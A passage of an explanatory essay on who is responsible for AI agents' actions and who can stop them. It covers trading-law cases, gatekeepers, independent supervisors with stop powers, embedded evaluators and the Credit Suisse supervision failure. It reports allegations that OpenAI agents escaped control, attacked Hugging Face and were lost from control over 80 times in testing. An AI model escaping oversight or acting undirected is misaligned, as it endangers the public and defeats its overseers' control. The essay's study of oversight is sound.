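It is less clear what "reasonable steps" would mean for an AI agent. There are well-known questions to ask about a new banking platform, such as how many customers it can handle at once, but a head of trading has no such list for an agent that may respond differently tomorrow. Reed and colleagues think that regulation that relies on people to foresee and control risks may become increasingly unworkable. They quote the FCA's *Mills Review* on a potential gap in regulators' ability to identify who is responsible for a decision made through AI.

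### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks before launch, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

For humans to be meaningfully accountable, a deployer should divide duties clearly between its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and set out its suppliers' duties in contracts. It should decide which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. It should also train approvers to recognise common failures and audit whether their oversight still works.

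The audit is the most valuable part, because an approval step that misses most errors can still look fine on paper.

The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. A firm could follow it and still lack full accountability, because the framework itself sets no penalty for a manager who fails in her duty. Dividing duties between four groups may also leave each group expecting another to act. The fund management company would still need to name one person who may halt the selling agent and must explain herself if she does not.

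### Whose knowledge counts?

Responsibility often depends on what somebody knew, which is hard to determine when two programs trade with each other. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which involved ordinary trading programs, not AI agents.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its own estimate, made about 98% of the market-making trades on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program to match. The program could no longer read prices from elsewhere and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled.

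On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then, that price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had too few orders left to calculate a price from, so it had used a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back.

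Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Under its terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had warned in a risk statement elsewhere on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was not part of the contract. They also refused to imply a right to cancel that contradicted the contract's terms. An exchange that wants to reverse extreme trades needs a rule allowing it before those trades happen.

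Quoine also argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew about it. No one at B2C2 had watched the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge therefore looked at what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew when he wrote it.

The appeal court's majority extended the period up to the moment of each contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. It found that he had not. He chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running when other orders were missing, and he never seriously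 expected anyone to trade at it. B2C2 won its contract claim by four judges to one, but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, proposed a different test. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a Singapore law article, he would have set a contract aside if it would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances that something had gone fundamentally wrong. His test would not depend on when anyone actually noticed the problem.

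Under the majority's test, B2C2 won because Boonen was not watching, but it could have lost if he had seen the order book emptying and let the program run in order to profit. A firm might conclude that it is safer not to look, though the words "should have known" limit how far it could rely on that.

The test also fits AI agents poorly. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody would have chosen a price that an agent worked out itself. A court could ask what the deployer knew when writing the mandate, but the deployer may never have thought about prices in an empty market. Mance's test is easier to apply because it does not require anyone to have had a particular thought at a particular time.

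### "The chatbot did it"

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the argument is unlikely to succeed elsewhere, since a program has no money to pay damages.

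The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, whoever uses an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the fund manager's agent offered a $50 share for 50 cents, she could probably get out of the sale, but she could not if it sold the share for $49. The model law has no force until a country adopts it, and if the buyer is also an agent, a court would still have to decide who "ought to have realised".

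Neither rule helps a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. In October 2026, Michael Selig, the chairman of the CFTC, asked whether regulators need a "know your agent" check, like the checks banks make on new customers. An agent can hold and trade cryptocurrency on a blockchain without a bank or broker, the firms that would normally identify the customer. Selig's example was a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. He also asked whether a developer should have to register if its software finds and makes trades for users, and who is responsible if the software gets out of control.

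According to *Kriptoda yapay zeka işlemlerini kim denetleyecek?*, a Turkish news report on the speech, Selig wants regulators to look at what the software does, who controls the trading and what the economic relationship is. He announced no new rule and said the views were his own. A regulator could use an agent identifier to find out who owns the refrigerator, but not whether the owner had any way to stop it.

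### California's case against OpenAI

A court may soon consider whether a company could have foreseen what its agents did. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and the creation of a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large.

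OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Without claiming that anyone directed the attack, the state argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Blycha and colleagues respond to the responsibility gap in the same way. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which would make it harder to call another loss of control a surprise.

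OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out his company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI show what precautions were normal, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

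These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for the two named companies would come to only

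> 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, which could make the total far higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders and any loss of profits probably matter more.

The complaint names companies but no executives. In June, by contrast, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns harm from a chatbot, so it may reveal more about when a chief executive is personally liable than about agents.

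### Do personal penalties make people too cautious?

People who fear personal penalties may protect themselves instead of their clients. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties at high risk of lawsuits, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. The doctors had an interest in complaining about lawsuits, but the figure is still high.

The same could happen on a trading desk. Suppose an alert suggests that the selling agent is faulty. A real fault would cost $1 million if the agent kept running, and halting it costs $50,000 in delays. The head of trading should halt the agent if

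> probability of a real fault > $50,000 ÷ $1 million = 5%

If there is a 20% chance that the agent is faulty, the operator should halt it, even though four out of five such halts will waste $50,000. A boss who judges him by results will criticise him for most of these correct decisions, and he may learn to let the agent run. If a regulator punishes him only for failing to halt a faulty agent, he may start halting it at a 1% chance of a fault, spending $50,000 to prevent an average loss of $10,000.

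The answer to both problems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, is to judge how the person made the decision rather than how it turned out. The Senior Managers regime does this in principle, since its test is whether a manager took reasonable steps, and the FCA has said it will not judge managers with hindsight. Blycha and colleagues note that Australian law protects directors' business judgements in a similar way, but only if the directors were informed.

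Hindsight is hard to set aside, though. In experiments that Baron and Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same medical decision as worse when they read that the patient had died, although the doctor had known the same facts either way. A firm could therefore have the decision reviewed by someone who has seen the alert, the data and the head of trading's reasons, but not what happened next. The head of trading would have to record those reasons at the time, but a sentence would be enough, and he could write it just after halting the agent.

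A careful manager and one who is merely good at paperwork may leave similar records, so judging managers by their process may not distinguish between them. Clients' compensation should not depend on whether the manager was at fault, because those who lost money through a reasonable decision would then receive nothing.

Results are still useful once there are enough of them. He is probably doing well if one in five of his halts turns out to have been necessary, but if only one in a hundred does, he is halting the agent too often, however good his reasons looked each time.

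## Who outside the firm can refuse?

If a head of trading keeps a faulty agent running for his bonus, his whole firm may support him. A company that earns more when its agents trade fast benefits from delaying a stop, and other people may bear most of the harm. But nearly everything an agent does passes through systems that other organisations run, and each organisation can refuse the part it handles.

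### The gatekeepers

The reaction times below are rough, because they depend on whether software or a person decides.

| Gatekeeper | What it can block | What it knows | Incentive | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | A client's orders, before they reach the exchange | The orders that this client sends through it | Earns commission, but may have to pay if the client cannot | Microseconds for automatic checks, minutes for a person |
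| Exchange | Any member's orders, or all trading in a share | Every order on its own market, but not the reason for it | Earns fees on trading, but needs prices that people trust | As for the broker |
| Clearing house | Further trading, by demanding collateral or suspending a member | Its members' positions | Loses money if a member fails | Minutes to hours, after the trade |
| Payment network or card issuer | A payment, or all payments from one card | The amount, the merchant and past spending | Earns fees on payments, but fraud costs it money | Seconds |
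| Cloud host | The computers and connections it rents out | Usage and traffic, but rarely the task | Earns more when customers use more | Often hours or days, after a complaint |
| Model developer | The model's answers | Requests and answers, but not everything the agent's tools do | Earns more when customers use the model more | Seconds for software, days if staff investigate |
| Public supervisor | Whatever the law lets it prohibit | What firms report and what it asks to see | No profit from speed, but political pressure and fear of blame | Hours to years |

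After a trade, a clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and guarantees the deal to both. If a member fails, the clearing house must cover any losses beyond the member's collateral, so it has a strong reason to refuse risky positions. But because it can only react after a trade, a demand for more collateral might keep a firm from selling again the next day but would come too late to stop it from selling over several minutes.

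Most gatekeepers guard mainly against their own losses. A broker has a legal duty to block orders above a client's limits, and would want to anyway if the client might not be able to pay. It has less to lose from a rich client whose agent places false buy orders to raise the price, because other investors bear the cost.

Each gatekeeper also sees only part of what the agent does. If the fund management company uses three brokers, and each lets it sell up to $20 million of shares a day, the agent could sell $60 million before all three had refused it. An exchange that received all the orders would see more of the agent's trading. EU exchanges must be able to cancel a member's open orders, for example when a breakdown stops the member from cancelling them itself.

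The model developer may have the best view of an agent's plans, since the agent sends a request to the developer's servers at each step. Some of those requests might contain a plan to place false orders. But the developer would have to find them among millions of others, and its contract with the customer may restrict what its staff can read.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Only the public supervisor in the table earns nothing from the agent's activity. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similarly independent supervisor inside each leading AI laboratory. The team would have the same access as employees and could halt a short, published list of actions:

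- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting agents operate outside a sandbox, a test environment closed off from other systems.

The proposal is for laboratories, but its last item would also suit a trading firm about to give its agent live access to a market.

The laboratories would pay for the supervisors through a common fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory could stop paying a supervisor who disagreed with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20% of that body's money, which means it would need at least five contributors.

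A supervisor would escalate a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The power to order a stop comes at the last step, and whoever holds it would not report to the chief executive. In banking, supervisors settle most problems with a question or a warning, which works because the bank knows an order may follow.

If each step took a day, a concern raised when the attack on Hugging Face began would have reached the independent body on the third day, as the attack was ending. The supervisor would therefore also need the short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which only the independent body could extend. Even an emergency stop would be too slow to block a single trade, so in a fast domain the supervisor would be most useful for refusing permission before an agent starts.

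The laboratory could appeal quickly against a stop. If someone overrode the supervisor, the public would learn who did it and why. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, so others could review them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the supervisor would still depend on the laboratory for access and expertise, and that many people qualified for the job have worked for a laboratory or will later. They propose fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor may join the laboratory's staff. Nobody has tried the arrangement at an AI company.

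### Evaluators who can only report

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 12 September that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to adopt the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

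On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

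In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs.

According to *The Law of Stop*, US state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, but they don't give outsiders the power to interrupt a running system either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that leading developers engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Anthropic says this would go further than the laws of California and New York. The evaluator could reveal that a company had never tested its kill function, but would have no power to trigger it.

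| Arrangement | What the outsider can see | Can the outsider stop anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Whatever an employee can | Yes, the actions on a published list, if a laboratory agrees to the proposal |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Whatever an employee can | No, they report |
| OpenAI's first four evaluators | The models, records and staff needed for each evaluation | No, they report |
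| Auditors and officials under state AI laws | What the company must disclose or have assessed | No, they report |
| Bank supervisor | The bank's records, plus inspections on site | Yes, up to withdrawing its licence |

A report can still lead to a stop if someone with the power to refuse reads it, such as a customer who could cancel a contract or an insurer who could withdraw cover. Anthropic has also argued that governments should have the authority to intervene when a deployed system poses significant risks, according to Outlook India, so it does not expect evaluators to handle those risks alone.

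### What happened at Credit Suisse

Bank supervision is the model for both the stop authority and Anthropic's evaluators, but supervisors do not always use their powers in time. In March 2023, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse nearly collapsed, and its rival UBS took it over with state support. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest power.

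According to its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that required action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. But it could not impose fines, and it had no equivalent of the UK's Senior Managers regime.

The Swiss parliament's inquiry was more critical. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) blames the bank's own management for the crisis, but says FINMA very rarely turned its demands into formal rulings. FINMA repeated some requests for years while the bank made little progress.

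FINMA had also made the bank's weakness harder to see. In 2017 it granted a "regulatory filter", a concession that let the parent company count more capital towards its legal requirements. Without the filter, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% in the third quarter of 2022, far below the legal requirement. With the filter, the parent appeared to have enough capital, so FINMA did not have to demand more or demand it sooner. The bank disclosed the filter's size, but in a way that outsiders could hardly understand. The committee considered the filter lawful but inappropriate. FINMA (2024) said it understood the criticism of how the filter was implemented and welcomed the committee's call for stronger powers.

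By 19 March 2023, FINMA had a restructuring order for Credit Suisse ready to sign. It would have wiped out the shareholders, replaced the chair and raised the bank's capital by about CHF 73 billion. But nobody had ever restructured a global bank of that importance this way, and the order would not have supplied the cash it needed. If the restructuring had failed, bankruptcy would have been the only option left. The authorities chose the UBS takeover instead, which was probably reasonable that weekend. FINMA made its bigger mistake earlier, when it could have refused the filter and made more of its demands binding but did not.

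Rosenbacke and colleagues' rules might have helped at that stage. If FINMA had needed to justify each decision to repeat a request instead of issuing an order, a reviewer could have asked why it was still waiting. But the rules would not have removed the political pressure on FINMA. The committee found that this pressure had grown and that relations between FINMA's chair and the finance minister had deteriorated before the chair resigned at the end of 2020.

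A supervisor of AI agents would have an easier decision in one respect, because pausing one firm's agent for an hour does far less damage than wiping out a bank's shareholders. Shutting down a model that thousands of companies rely on is closer to the Credit Suisse case. For such a model, the supervisor needs milder powers, such as disabling one capability or banning new uses, and must be willing to use them early.

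### Agents that pass few gatekeepers

A person can download a model, run it as an agent on a home computer and give it a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent can then trade on a decentralised exchange, a set of programs on a blockchain that swaps tokens under fixed rules. No broker, clearing house, cloud host or model developer needs to approve the trade. Some stablecoin issuers could freeze the agent's tokens, and companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money could refuse to serve its owner, but usually only after the trade.

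The gap is smaller for ordinary shares, which still mostly trade through brokers and clearing houses, but it is hard to close for everything else. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that once anyone can download a model, there is no single company in which to place a supervisor.

*The Law of Stop* proposes a duty to keep a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, and an emergency power to order a stop in the underlying infrastructure. For example, an official might order an internet provider to disconnect the agent's computer. This could stop an agent that has no other gatekeeper, but it would cut off everyone else who uses that connection, and a government could misuse the power against its critics. The article also calls for safeguards that still work when a stop fails, such as backup systems that do not depend on AI, though these safeguards cost money even if nobody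 needs them.

### Stops across borders

A trading firm that cannot run its agent in London might run it from another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would let a supervisor stop a laboratory's work, and it has the same weakness. A laboratory facing a stop to years of work could leave the agreement, restructure, or move the work abroad.

They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of dealing with a laboratory, since it needs them wherever it is based. That would depend on companies turning down profitable business. They would also delay the binding limits on training and release until a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind its rivals. Until then, though, nobody could enforce those limits.

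Durable oversight would need laws, and countries would have to coordinate them. The Basel Committee, which sets common standards for banks, brings together authorities from 28 jurisdictions, but each country still supervises its own banks. Even with those standards, the Swiss regulator FINMA spent months preparing the Credit Suisse restructuring with US and UK authorities. Authorities would likewise need to agree in advance on how to stop a fast agent, including which country may order the stop and which others will enforce it.

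A stop can also affect more people than the government intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to *The Law of Stop*.

### People who lose from a wrongful stop

Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. The government cited a way around the model's safeguards but published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders cannot tell who was right. Users lost the service for up to 19 days and had no say in the decision.

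Private gatekeepers can make the same mistake, and their incentives may encourage it. Suppose an agent might cause $500,000 of damage to other people. Suspending its owner's cloud account would cost the owner and its customers $100,000, and the cloud host $1,000 in fees. Counting everyone's losses, the host should suspend the account if

> probability of the damage > $101,000 ÷ $500,000 ≈ 20%

If the host is not liable for the damage, it has no direct financial reason to suspend the account at all. If it is liable for the damage but not for a wrongful suspension, it gains from suspending the account whenever the probability is above

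> $1,000 ÷ $500,000 = 0.2%

If the host suspended customers whose agents each had a 1% probability of causing the damage, it would suspend 99 harmless customers for every one whose agent would have caused it. Making the host pay for wrongful suspensions would correct this, but the host might then wait too long for evidence in doubtful cases.

When a public authority stops an agent, a fast appeal would help the company, but a hospital or a shopper who relied on the agent might have no right to be heard. Letting them take part in the appeal would be fairer but slower. Clear rules for restarting would also help. *The Law of Stop* examined 40 sets of AI rules and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none dealt fully with when a system may run again.

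An emergency stop that expires automatically, such as the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, limits how long users have to wait if the supervisor stops an agent by mistake. But a dangerous agent may start again if the independent body does not extend the stop in time.
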